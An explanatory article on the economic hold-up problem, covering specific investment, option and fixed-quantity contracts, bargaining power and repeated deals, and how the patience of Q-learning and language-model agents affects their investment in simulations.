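# Hold-up underinvestment among reinforcement-learning agents, and the effect of myopia

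## The hold-up problem and how a learning agent works

The hold-up problem is an economic explanation for why trading partners invest too little in each other. One party spends money on something that only a particular partner can use, and the two settle the price only afterwards, when the partner can bargain for a share of the return. Expecting this, the first party spends less than would be best for the two together, or nothing. The standard derivation assumes that the parties know the whole game and reason backward from the end. Software agents that learn by trial and error do neither, which raises the question of whether they also underinvest, and whether the weight they give to future rewards matters.

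In one simulation, short-sighted agents came close to the underinvestment that theory predicts, while patient agents largely avoided it in one favourable case. Mitsch (2023), in *The impact of surplus sharing on the outcomes of specific investments*, simulated a selling and a buying division of one firm. Each division was an agent using a form of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps revising its estimate of the reward from each action. Theory predicted that each division would invest 4, while 10 would have maximised their joint profit. When the divisions had identical investment costs, myopic agents, which count only the current round's reward, invested 5.04 on average. Patient agents, which give the next round's reward nine tenths of the weight of the current one, invested 9.59. When the costs differed sharply, patient agents invested less than myopic ones. The simulation fixed each division's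 share of the value that their trade created, so the agents never bargained, and the averages don't show whether agents would learn to hold each other up.

### One unit, adapted for one buyer

The numbers in this example come from a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) later gave the same numbers to agents built on large language models, in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* A seller has one unit, worth 10 to the only possible buyer. The seller can spend 8 to adapt the unit to the buyer's needs, which raises its value to the buyer to 22. Nobody else has any use for it, adapted or not. In one of the business cases that Yao and colleagues wrote, the unit treats seawater, and adapting it means fitting it to the filter collars in one aquarium's tank walls.

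Adapting is worthwhile for the pair because it adds 12 to the unit's value and costs 8. The example has no other production cost, so the two parties together make 14 if the seller adapts and 10 if it does not.

Suppose the buyer sees whether the seller has adapted and then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a single price that the seller can only accept or reject. The buyer offers 1. A seller that has adapted finishes at 1 − 8 = −7 if it accepts and at −8 if it rejects, so it accepts. The 8 is a sunk cost that the seller cannot recover, so it does not affect this decision. A seller that had not adapted would receive the same offer, accept it, and finish at 1. Adapting therefore costs the seller 8 and earns it nothing, while the buyer gains the full 12.

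The assumption that only the buyer can make an offer is extreme, but the seller's problem remains without it. Surplus is the value that trade creates for both parties before investment costs. If they split it equally, the seller receives 5 (half of 10) without adapting and 11 (half of 22) if it adapts. Adapting therefore raises its revenue by 6 but costs 8, so its profit falls from 5 to 3. Because the seller pays the whole cost but receives only a share of the 12 gained, it adapts only if that share exceeds 8/12, or two thirds.

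| Seller's share of the surplus | Seller's profit without adapting | Seller's profit after adapting | Does adapting pay the seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −8 | No |
| One half | 5 | 3 | No |
| Two thirds | 6.67 | 6.67 | No difference |
| Three quarters | 7.5 | 8.5 | Yes |
| All | 10 | 14 | Yes |

The buyer can lose from this as well. Under an equal split, the seller does not adapt the unit and the buyer gets 5. If the buyer could commit to giving the seller three quarters, the seller would adapt the unit and the buyer would get a quarter of 22, which is 5.5. A promise alone is not enough, because the seller knows that once it has paid for the adaptation, the buyer can get 11 by going back to an equal split.

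### Specific investments and the contracts that fail to protect them

The adaptation is a specific investment, meaning spending that the investor cannot recover and that is worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. Its outside value is zero in the example, but other investments can be less specific. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) calculates how specific the investment in a printing press is. A publisher agrees to pay the press's owner $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment costs another $4,000. The press would earn $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere, and a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day to use it where it stands.

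Once the owner has installed the press, the first publisher can push the price down almost to $3,500 before the owner does better by switching customers, so the owner risks losing $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the owner would risk losing $3,000 a day, which is the price minus the running costs and the press's value elsewhere. The owner can also put pressure on the publisher. A newspaper with no other press available loses heavily from any delay, so the owner can extract more by alleging a breakdown. Klein and colleagues expected both sides to make fewer specific investments to avoid being locked in.

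In the example, the buyer and seller cannot solve the problem by signing a contract in advance that pays the seller more if it adapts the unit. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted it, but no court can verify this. A contract that fixes the price at 15 also fails. The seller would earn 15 by leaving the unit alone and 7 by adapting it, so it would not adapt it. The buyer refuses to sign because it would be paying 15 for a unit worth 10.

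Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, considered investments that are too complex to describe in advance or that consist of managerial effort no outsider can check. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, considered contracts with built-in rules for revising the terms. They found that such rules have limited effect because the two parties can still discard the contract and negotiate another. Klein and colleagues pointed out that even a clear and enforceable contract leaves some room for hold-up because litigation is slow and costly. They argued that, in practice, traders also rely on the threat of taking their future business elsewhere. This threat works only on a partner who cares about future business, so it offers no protection in a one-off sale.

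The idea of hold-up developed over about fifteen years. Oliver Williamson's 1971 paper on vertical integration (making an input in-house instead of buying it) distinguished generic assets, which serve any partner, from specific ones, which leave supplier and buyer dependent on each other. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), restated the conclusion that ordinary market contracts usually suffice for generic assets, while the case for combining the two in one firm strengthens as mutual dependence grows. Klein and colleagues focused mainly on opportunism after a contract is signed, and credited Victor Goldberg's 1976 work on government regulation with analyzing what Goldberg called the "hold up" problem.

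Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, formalized the argument as a bargaining model of a firm and a union. Without a binding contract, the firm invests less than it would with one if the union has any power. It behaves as if capital cost more than its purchase price, and this implicit cost rises with the union's power. Above a critical level of power, the union is also worse off than under a binding contract. The buyer who would gain by committing to a quarter of the surplus is in a similar position.

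Grossman and Hart argued that whoever owns an asset decides everything the contract left out, and so has more bargaining power when the parties divide the surplus. A firm that buys its supplier therefore has more reason to invest, while the supplier has less. In their model every pattern of ownership distorts some investment, so the best the parties can do is choose the pattern that distorts it least.

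### Reasoning from the last move

Economists predict the outcome of the example by backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first and assuming that each party chooses the action with the highest payoff for itself. The seller moves last and accepts any positive price. The buyer knows this, so it offers 1 whether or not the seller has adapted the unit. (The buyer may even offer 0, since a seller with no alternative loses nothing by accepting.) The seller would therefore get −7 by adapting the unit and 1 by not adapting it, so it does not adapt. If an equal split replaces the offer and reply, the payoffs are 3 and 5, and the seller still does not adapt.

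This arithmetic is easy, but it assumes that the seller knows what the unit is worth to the buyer in both conditions and can count on the buyer to act in its own interest at a later stage. Mitsch called assumptions of this kind "heroic" and built agents that do without them. Neither division in the simulation knows the other's profit function or holds any belief about how the other makes its decisions. In the later stages, the simulation sets the efficient quantity to trade and divides the surplus, so each agent only has to learn how much to invest.

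### Learning from rewards alone

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves by trying actions and keeping track of the rewards that follow. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, in 1989. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) explained that the agent successively improves its evaluations of particular actions in particular states. A state is the situation in which the agent chooses, an action is what it chooses, and a reward is the number it receives as a result. In Mitsch's simulation, the state is the pair of investments the two divisions made in the previous round, the action is the amount a division invests now, and the reward is that division's own profit for the round.

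The agent keeps one estimate, a Q-value, for each combination of state and action. In Mitsch's simulation all of them begin at zero. After each round the agent revises the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a the action and r the reward. The last term is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in the next state, s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to new experience over the old estimate; Mitsch used 0.5, which weighs them equally. The discount factor γ is the weight on reward one round later. At 0.9, a reward two rounds away counts for 0.81 of its value and one ten rounds away for about 0.35. The factor must be below 1, or the estimates would keep growing as long as the simulation ran.

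Suppose a seller repeatedly plays the 8, 10 and 22 example under an equal split, and its current estimate for adapting is 4. It adapts and makes a profit of 3. In the next state, its highest estimate is 10. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the profit plus the discounted estimate is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, so the estimate for adapting rises to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8. For a myopic agent, whose discount factor is 0, the 10 has no effect and the estimate falls to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5.

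If the myopic agent keeps trying both actions, its estimate for adapting falls to 3.25, then 3.125, and settles at 3, while its estimate for leaving the unit alone settles at 5. The agent ends up with the same choice that backward induction gives, even though it was not given the rules and does not represent the buyer.

Patience alone would not change that choice. The seller's actions in this example don't affect what it can earn in the next round, so a patient agent's estimates would settle at 50 for leaving the unit alone and 48 for adapting it, the same gap of 2. A high discount factor can change behaviour only where today's investment affects what the agent can earn later.

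All of this depends on the agent trying both actions, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate might not do so. For example, a myopic seller might start with both estimates at zero and adapt the unit first. The profit of 3 raises the estimate for adapting to 1.5, while the estimate for leaving the unit alone stays at zero, so the seller keeps adapting and never discovers that the other action yields a profit of 5. Learning agents therefore need to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that do not currently look best.

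Mitsch compared three ways of doing this. Under the ε-greedy policy, the agent picks at random with a probability that falls from 1 to 0 over the learning period, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The upper confidence bound policy adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions. The main experiments used the Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), so a large β makes the choice nearly random. Mitsch lowered β from 50 to 10 during learning. For two actions whose estimates differ by 10, that raises the chance of picking the better one from 55 to 73 per cent. Even at the final setting, small differences in profit have little effect on the choice. With a gap of 2, as in the example, the agent would still pick the worse action 45 per cent of the time.

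Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent's environment responds to it by fixed rules. This condition fails when two agents learn side by side, because each is part of the other's environment and changes its behaviour as it learns. Mitsch noted reports that ordinary Q-learning performs poorly among several agents for this reason, and used a variant, fuzzy Q-learning, that blends neighbouring estimates and settles faster. But the partner still keeps changing its behaviour, so the return a division learns to expect from a given investment depends on how much its partner was investing while the division learned.

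## How much investment the theory predicts

Mitsch's two benchmarks, investments of 10 and 4, come from a model in which both parties invest before they trade. Mitsch simplified it from the model in Edlin and Reichelstein's *Specific Investment Under Negotiated Transfer Pricing* (1995), in which two divisions can sign a fixed-price contract before they invest. Edlin and Reichelstein found that such a contract leads to efficient investment, even though the divisions will probably renegotiate it later. Mitsch's divisions have no contract, so the prediction of 4 applies only to parties without one.

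### Two parties with equal costs

The seller makes a component, and the buyer finishes and sells it. Without investment, each component costs the seller 60 to make. The buyer earns 100 − 6q on each of q components, so the more it sells, the less it earns on each. Every unit of investment by the seller (I_S) cuts the cost of each component by 1, and every unit of investment by the buyer (I_B) adds 1 to the revenue from each. Trading q components therefore creates a surplus of (40 + I_S + I_B)q − 6q². The surplus is highest when q is (40 + I_S + I_B)/12. The model assumes that the parties always agree on this quantity, which gives:

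surplus = (40 + I_S + I_B)² / 24

A party that invests I pays λI²/2, where λ determines how steeply the cost rises. The seller then receives a share Γ of the surplus, and the buyer gets the rest. In the symmetric case, Γ and both parties' λ are 0.5, so investing I costs I²/4 and the marginal cost is I/2.

For the pair, one more unit of investment is worth q, because it gains 1 on each of the q components. Joint profit is highest where this gain equals the extra cost. If both invest I, that means:

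(40 + 2I)/12 = I/2, so I = 10

This is the first-best investment. The parties trade 5 components and create a surplus of 150. Each has spent 25, so their joint profit is 100.

A party that cares only about its own profit does a different sum. It still pays the whole cost of its investment but receives half of the return, so the left-hand side halves:

(40 + 2I)/24 = I/2, so I = 4

This is the second-best investment. Trade falls to 4 components and the surplus to 96. Each party spends 4 and finishes with 44, for a joint profit of 88.

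The parties would each make 50 if both invested 10, but neither would stick to that in a single round. If the buyer invests 10, the seller does best by investing 4.55. Its share of the surplus drops from 75 to 61.98, but its investment cost drops further, from 25 to 5.17, so its profit rises to 56.82. The buyer is left with 36.98. The seller's best investment is (40 + I_B)/11, so it rises only from 3.64 to 4.55 as the buyer's investment, I_B, rises from 0 to 10. The buyer's best investment follows the same formula, so each party's investment is the best response to the other's only when both invest 4.

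Dividing the surplus differently does not solve the problem, because each party would have to receive the full return on its own investment to invest efficiently, and their shares must add up to one. If the seller received the entire surplus, it would invest 8 and the buyer nothing, for a joint profit of 80.

### When one party invests more cheaply

In Mitsch's most lopsided case, λ is 5/6 for the seller and 1/6 for the buyer, so the same investment costs the seller five times as much as the buyer. First-best investment is 10 for the seller and 50 for the buyer, with a joint profit of 166.67.

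In the model, the firm's headquarters chooses the value of Γ that maximises joint profit, given that the divisions will then invest in their own interest. Here that value is 0.1. Headquarters gives the buyer most of the return because the buyer's investment is cheaper. The seller, who receives a tenth of the surplus, invests 0.74, the buyer invests 33.33, and joint profit is 135.80.

| | Seller invests | Buyer invests | Components traded | Surplus | Investment costs | Joint profit |
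|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither party invests | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 66.67 | 0 | 66.67 |
| Equal costs, second-best | 4 | 4 | 4 | 96 | 8 | 88 |
| Equal costs, first-best | 10 | 10 | 5 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Unequal costs, second-best | 0.74 | 33.33 | 6.17 | 228.62 | 92.82 | 135.80 |
| Unequal costs, first-best | 10 | 50 | 8.33 | 416.67 | 250 | 166.67 |

An equal split would do much worse in this case, with a joint profit of 115.65. Giving the buyer everything would yield 133.33, almost as much as the best division. The buyer would invest only 40, even though it would keep the full return, because the seller would invest nothing. The parties would then trade fewer components, so each unit of the buyer's investment would be worth less.

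The first-best outcome would also leave the seller with no profit. The seller would receive a tenth of the 416.67 surplus, or 41.67, which is exactly what an investment of 10 costs it. Under the second-best outcome, it makes a profit of 22.63.

### Who makes the offer, and who can go elsewhere

The sharing parameter stands in for bargaining, so its value depends on how the parties would bargain. A party that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer gets the whole surplus. With many rounds of offers, the division moves towards one half. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, analysed a game in which the parties take turns making offers, the seller makes the first and last offers, and every refusal carries a small risk ε that the talks end for good. In the last round, the buyer gets nothing. One round earlier, the buyer can keep a share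 ε, because the seller would rather accept than risk a breakdown. Working backward through many rounds, the buyer's share approaches (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is 49.5 per cent when the risk is 2 per cent.

Another customer may also affect the price. In the earlier example, the seller can spend 8 to raise a unit's value to the buyer from 10 to 22. If the two would split the surplus equally, an adapted unit brings the seller 11. If a second customer would pay 9 for it, the seller gains nothing by threatening to leave, since it would lose 2 by doing so. If the second customer would pay 14, the threat is credible and the first buyer has to match that offer. Under this outside-option principle, an alternative matters only if it is better than what the bargainer would get anyway, and it then sets a minimum on what the bargainer receives.

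Economists had often modelled alternatives differently, by guaranteeing each party its outside value and splitting the rest. On that approach, the bid of 9 would raise the seller's price to 15.5. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) derived the newer prediction from a model of strategic bargaining and reported that it did well against the conventional one in the laboratory.

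An outside option protects an investment if the option binds after the investment is made and would be worth less without the investment. Suppose the second customer would pay 14 for an adapted unit and nothing for an unadapted one. Adapting then raises the seller's revenue from 5 to 14, a gain of 9, which exceeds the cost of 8. If the second customer would pay only 12, the gain is 7 and the seller does not adapt the unit. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) applies similar reasoning to developers who build AI agents on someone else's platform. If developers can take their workflows and task records to a rival, the platform cannot capture the whole return by raising its fees, so they invest more.

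Neither the two-division model nor the original 8, 10 and 22 example has a second customer, so any protection against hold-up has to come from a contract.

### A right to buy at 15

A fixed price of 15 fails in the example because the seller would collect it without adapting the unit. An option contract instead lets the buyer choose whether to purchase the unit at 15 after seeing whether the seller has adapted it. If the buyer declines, no sale can ever take place.

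The buyer gains 7 by buying an adapted unit at 15 and would lose 5 on an unadapted one. The seller therefore earns 15 − 8 = 7 if it adapts and nothing if it doesn't, so it adapts. No court has to verify the adaptation, because the buyer will choose to pay only for an adapted unit. Any price between 10 and 22 has this effect. The buyer would buy either kind of unit at a price below 10 and neither at a price above 22.

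Now suppose the option is renegotiable, so that the buyer may decline it and make a take-it-or-leave-it offer instead. Once the seller has spent the 8 to adapt the unit, the buyer gains 7 if it exercises the option, but 21 if it lets the option lapse and offers 1, which the seller accepts. The seller finishes at −7, as it would without a contract, so a seller that foresees this does not adapt.

The contract fails even when the seller has some bargaining power. Suppose the seller's share is s, so that free bargaining would give it 22s for an adapted unit and 10s for an unadapted one. The buyer exercises the option only when the fixed price is lower than the price it expects from bargaining, so the option can only cap what the seller receives. The cap may reduce the revenue from an adapted unit, but it can't widen the 12s gap between the two prices, so a seller that would not have adapted without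 the contract will not adapt with it.

A renegotiable option can even discourage investment. Suppose the seller makes the final offer, asking for 22 if it has adapted the unit and 10 if it hasn't, and adapting costs 8. Without a contract, the seller earns 14 by adapting and 10 otherwise, so it adapts. With a renegotiable option at 15, the buyer would exercise the option on an adapted unit instead of paying 22. The seller would then earn only 7 by adapting, so it prefers to sell an unadapted unit for 10. Yao and colleagues tested both this reversal and the standard version with language-model agents.

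A clause that forbids renegotiation would not help much, because the parties can still agree to discard the contract. Edlin and Reichelstein similarly point out that if a court orders production of 5 units when 7 would be efficient, it will not generally stop the parties from trading the other 2.

### Contracts that survive renegotiation

Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) showed in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* that a simple contract can produce efficient investment and trade even if the parties can renegotiate it. The contract lets the seller decide whether to deliver, and sets one payment if it delivers and another if it does not. The result holds as long as courts can verify delivery, and the parties do not need to design a special procedure for renegotiating.

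Edlin and Reichelstein showed in 1996 how an ordinary contract for a fixed quantity can have the same effect. The symmetric case of the two-division model illustrates their argument. Before investing, the divisions sign a contract for 5 components at 65 each, which either can enforce. Each extra unit the seller invests saves it 1 on each of the 5 components, and because the price is fixed, it keeps the whole saving of 5. At an investment of 10, another unit of investment also costs 5, so the seller invests 10. The same reasoning applies to the buyer, so both invest at the first-best level.

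Demand may turn out higher or lower than the parties expected. Suppose that, after both have invested 10, the efficient quantity is equally likely to be 6 or 4:

- At 6, one more unit of the seller's investment is worth 6 to the pair. The seller keeps the saving on the 5 contracted components and half the saving on the sixth, which the parties have to bargain over, for a total of 5.5. Edlin and Reichelstein called the missing half a "holdup tax".
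- At 4, the investment is worth 4 to the pair. The seller saves on the 4 components it makes. It also gains half the saving on the fifth, because the buyer has to compensate it for not making that one. It receives 4.5, and the extra half is a "breach subsidy".

The seller receives 5 on average, which is also the average value to the pair. The tax and the subsidy cancel because the contract specifies the average efficient quantity. Edlin and Reichelstein proved that this works for both investors at once, and for any constant division of the gains from renegotiation. They assumed that investment changes the value or cost of every unit by the same amount, as it does in Mitsch's model.

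The incentive to invest also depends on the legal remedy. The example uses specific performance, in which a court orders the parties to do what they agreed. Courts more often award expectation damages, a payment that leaves the injured party as well off as if the other had kept the contract. Expectation damages can still give the right incentive when only one party invests. They generally fail when both invest, because the party that breaks the contract pays the other's damages and gets no subsidy to offset its own holdup tax. Edlin and Reichelstein suggested that the two parties might therefore do better within a single firm, with headquarters strictly enforcing internal contracts.

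### Investments that benefit the partner

All of these contracts protect an investor that benefits directly from its own investment, for instance through lower production costs. In the 8, 10 and 22 example, the seller pays for the investment and the buyer's value rises. *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Che and Hausch, 1999) calls the first kind of investment "selfish" and the second "cooperative". It finds that contracting has no value for cooperative investments if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate.

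We can see why by changing the two-division model so that the seller's investment raises the buyer's revenue by 1 per component, and the buyer's investment lowers the seller's cost by 1. The formula for the surplus stays the same, and without a contract each party still invests 4. But under the contract for 5 components at 65, both invest nothing, and joint profit is 66.67, compared with 88 without a contract. Because the price stays at 65, the buyer gets the whole benefit of the seller's investment on those 5 components. The seller could gain only from bargaining over a sixth component, and at the first-best investments there is no sixth component to trade. The same reasoning applies to the buyer's investment.

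The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different investments. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* covers an intermediate case, in which an agent invests in an asset that is worth more to the principal but also has some value to the agent. Investing improves the agent's position in the renegotiation because the agent could keep the asset. Option contracts achieve the first-best investment when this effect outweighs the hold-up. The seller's investment has no such effect, because an unsold adapted unit is worth nothing to the seller.

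Damages also work differently for cooperative investments. In *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments*, Che and Chung (1999) found that expectation damages induce no investment. Reliance damages, which reimburse a party for what it spent expecting the other to keep the contract, lead to efficient investment if the parties can renegotiate. Reliance damages would be hard to use in the example because no court can verify that the seller adapted the unit.

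The kind of investment also determines whether secrecy helps. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, described Faruk Gul's earlier result that selfish investments the partner cannot see are nearly efficient, even if the investor never makes an offer, provided that the partner can revise its offers often. Pei and Vairo found that underinvestment returns if both sides try to build a reputation for stubbornness and the benefit of investing is large. Secrecy removes the incentive to make a cooperative investment, because a buyer that cannot tell whether the unit is adapted will not pay the seller more for adapting it.

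### Does declining the option end it?

Economists still disagreed about buyers' options after 1999. In the example, the renegotiable option fails partly because it lapses before the buyer offers 1. If the option were still open, the seller could refuse and wait, knowing that the buyer would rather pay 15 than go without a unit worth 22. In *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored*, Lyon and Rasmusen (2004) examined how to model a buyer that threatens to act inefficiently to bargain for better terms. Under the approach they favoured, a buyer's option is enough to secure first-best investment. In *The Limitations of Buyer-Option Contracts in Solving the Holdup Problem*, Wickelgren (2007) replied that hold-up returns for cooperative investments if the parties discount the future and can bargain for long enough.

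Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* gives an example in which both outcomes are possible. An inventor can make an investment that raises a product's value to a manufacturer from 2 to 10. If they split the value equally without a contract, the inventor receives 5 after investing and 1 otherwise, so it invests only if the cost is no more than 4. Suppose instead that a contract gives the manufacturer a permanent right to produce the product for 9. Without the investment, the manufacturer would not pay 9 for something worth 2, so they negotiate a new price of 1. With the investment, the manufacturer may pay the 9, in which case the inventor gains 8, the full value of its investment.

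The outside-option principle suggests that the manufacturer should ignore the contract, since exercising its right leaves it with 1 and bargaining would give it 5. Watson showed that this is not the only equilibrium. If both parties expect the manufacturer to produce under the contract as soon as an offer fails, the inventor rejects anything below 9. The manufacturer then gains nothing by waiting, so it does produce. If both expect it to hold out, the inventor settles for 5, and its gain from investing is back to 4. When the option stays open, the prediction therefore depends on what the parties expect of each other. Backward induction gives a single answer in the 8, 10 and 22 example because the option lapses and the last offer is final.

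## Three ways in which short-sightedness can matter

The two-division model treats everything in a deal as happening at once, so its predictions of 10 and 4 contain no discount factor. But time can pass between investing and receiving the return, between one offer and the next, or between one deal and the next. Impatience has a different effect in each case, and an impatient partner can even make an investment safer.

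### Waiting for the return

Suppose each division pays for its investment in one step and receives its half of the surplus in the next. The cost is still I²/4, but the return now has a weight of γ, the discount factor. With equal costs, the model then gives:

γ × (40 + 2I)/24 = I/2, so I = 40γ/(12 − 2γ)

In the model, each division's calculated investment is 0 when γ is 0, 1.82 when γ is 0.5 and 3.53 when γ is 0.9. As γ approaches 1, investment approaches 4 but never exceeds it. Greater patience offsets the delay, but each division still receives only half of what its investment earns.

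Delay would lower investment even without hold-up. If headquarters chose both investments and discounted the return in the same way, it would choose 40γ/(6 − 2γ), which is 8.57 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 4 when it is 0.5. So an investment of 4 isn't always a sign of hold-up. Longer delays lower investment further. If the return took ten steps to arrive, divisions with a discount factor of 0.9 would invest 1.23.

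The same thing happens in the example where a seller spends 8 to raise a unit's value from 10 to 22. A seller with three quarters of the surplus gains 9 in revenue by adapting the unit. If the buyer pays one step later, the seller adapts only if its discount factor is at least 8/9, or about 0.89. A myopic seller would not adapt even if it kept the whole surplus.

Whether this matters in a simulation depends on how the programmer times the rewards. In Mitsch's simulation, the cost and the return arrive in the same step. A myopic division's immediate reward therefore includes the return on its investment, and the prediction for it is 4. If the cost came in one step and the return in the next, the same division would learn to invest nothing, which could easily be mistaken for an extreme case of hold-up.

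### Patience as bargaining power

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two parties take turns proposing how to split a surplus, and each refusal delays agreement by one step. Bargaining theorists usually write the discount factor as δ, so let δ₁ be the first proposer's discount factor and δ₂ the other party's.

Call the share that the first proposer keeps x, and the share that the other party would keep if it were proposing y. The other party can refuse and keep y one step later, which is worth δ₂y to it now. The first proposer offers exactly that, so x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives:

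x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

The parties agree on the first offer, so neither actually waits. What matters is how much each would lose by waiting.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the case of equal discount factors. The first proposer gets two thirds at 0.5, 0.53 at 0.9 and 0.5025 at 0.99, so the advantage of going first almost disappears when both parties are patient. Unequal patience has a much larger effect. A proposer with a discount factor of 0.5 gets only 0.18 against a partner at 0.9. As the time between offers shrinks, its share falls towards 0.13, because it also loses the advantage of going first.

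The next table applies these shares to the two-division model with equal costs. The seller makes the first offer in the same step as the investments, so that delay does not affect the return. The figures are calculated from the two models combined.

| Seller's discount factor | Buyer's discount factor | Seller's share | Seller invests | Buyer invests | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 4.21 | 3.79 | 87.98 |
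| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.45 | 6.55 | 84.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 7.27 | 0.73 | 82.64 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 7.20 | 82.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 80 |

The two investments always add up to 8, so impatience moves investment from one division to the other without changing the total. Joint profit still falls, because concentrating the investment in one division costs more than spreading it.

Myopia in the *partner* can solve the hold-up problem. In the 8, 10 and 22 example, the seller adapts the unit if it expects more than two thirds of the surplus. Suppose a myopic buyer makes the first offer to a seller with a discount factor of 0.9, and the seller can refuse and make a counteroffer. The seller could take the whole surplus one step later, because a myopic buyer gives no weight to what it might get by refusing the counteroffer. The buyer therefore has to offer nine tenths now, and the seller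 adapts. The buyer's impatience makes no difference in the original example, which has no counteroffers, or in Mitsch's simulation, where the shares are fixed.

### The prospect of future deals

If the same parties deal with each other again and again, each can make its future investments depend on what the other has done. Suppose both divisions follow a trigger strategy: invest 10 as long as both have always done so, and otherwise invest 4 in every later round. Cooperation gives each division 50 a round. A division that cheats does best by investing 4.55, which earns it 56.82 once and 44 in every round after that. It has no reason to cheat if:

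50/(1 − γ) ≥ 56.82 + 44γ/(1 − γ)

This holds when γ is at least (56.82 − 50)/(56.82 − 44), or 0.53. The threshold is calculated from the two-division model and has the same form as the one in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where Garrido-Merchán derives a threshold of 0.5 for a standard set of payoffs.

Less patient divisions can still cooperate partially. By the same calculation, a trigger strategy can support equal investments of up to (100 + 252γ)/(25 − 3γ), capped at the efficient level of 10. This maximum is 4 for myopic divisions, 6.72 at a discount factor γ of 0.25 and 9.62 at 0.5.

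If the divisions can invest only in steps of 5, they can't choose intermediate amounts. The one-round equilibrium becomes 5 each, with a profit of 45.83, and the best deviation from 10 is to 5, which earns 56.77. The threshold rises to 0.62, mainly because the punishment is milder. Mitsch stored each division's possible investments in steps of 5, but fuzzy Q-learning blends them, which allows amounts in between.

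Punishment can also be temporary, as in tit-for-tat, where each party copies what the other did last time. In Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat raises the threshold from 0.5 to two thirds, because a party can profit by alternating between cheating and cooperating. In the two-division model with investments of 5 and 10, the threshold stays at 0.62, because a division that alternates has to invest 10 every other round while its partner invests 5, and it makes only 38.02 in those rounds.

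Only the party that can gain by cheating needs to be patient. In the 8, 10 and 22 example, suppose the buyer promises to pay 9 for an adapted unit in every deal. The seller makes 1, the same as it would by selling an unadapted unit for 1, and the buyer makes 13. If the buyer breaks its promise and offers 1, it makes 21 once. The seller then stops adapting, and the buyer makes 9 in each later deal. The buyer keeps its promise if its discount factor is at least two thirds. A price slightly above 9 would make the seller prefer to adapt, and would raise the threshold slightly. The seller can be completely myopic, because each deal covers its cost.

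Repeated deals can also affect an investment that a party makes only once. *Investing in a Relationship* considers a principal who invests before a series of dealings with an agent who may bargain for part of the return. When both can observe the return, informal agreements can encourage more investment than formal contracts, because the principal also invests to make those agreements work better.

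Besides patience, this kind of cooperation requires that the parties not know which deal is the last. If they both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, and by backward induction the two-division model unravels to 4 in every round. Mitsch's simulation stops after 1,100 rounds, but the divisions do not observe the round number, so they cannot reason this way. The parties also need some memory because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, agents whose choices ignore the past can only repeat an equilibrium of the single round. Mitsch's divisions observe both investments from the previous round, which is enough to follow a trigger strategy.

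Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because investing 4 in every round remains an equilibrium at any discount factor. According to the folk theorem for repeated games, sufficiently patient parties can support almost any feasible payoffs that are better for each than the worst the others could force on it. Garrido-Merchán therefore concludes that saying two agents "reached an equilibrium" conveys almost nothing, and that the learning method and the agents' memory help determine which equilibrium they reach.

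In some cases no amount of patience is enough to sustain first-best investment. When the seller's investment costs five times as much as the buyer's and the seller gets a tenth of the surplus, first-best investment leaves the seller with no profit. The seller could make at least 6.67 a round by investing nothing, whatever the buyer did. No threat about future rounds can make it accept less than that, so there is no theoretical reason to expect patient divisions to reach the first-best outcome in this case.

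### Investing until the parties agree

Patience can also weaken hold-up within a single deal. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* (Che and Sákovics, 2004), the parties can keep adding to their investments until they agree on terms. If they are patient enough, underinvestment need not occur.

When one party has invested too little, its partner expects it to catch up later. Suppose each division in the two-division model is equally likely to make the next offer, and both can invest more after a refusal. Both are supposed to invest 10, but the seller stops early. The buyer expects the seller to make up the difference in the next step, so it will not accept much less than half of the full surplus. The seller therefore bears most of the loss it has caused, whereas in the ordinary model the buyer would bear half.

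Solving the symmetric case shows that the divisions can support equal investments of up to 40/(10 − 6γ), where γ is the discount factor. This maximum is 4 when γ is 0, 5.71 when it is 0.5 and 8.70 when it is 0.9, and it approaches 10 as γ approaches 1. Lower investments, down to 4, are also equilibria, because each division's choice depends on what the other expects it to add later.

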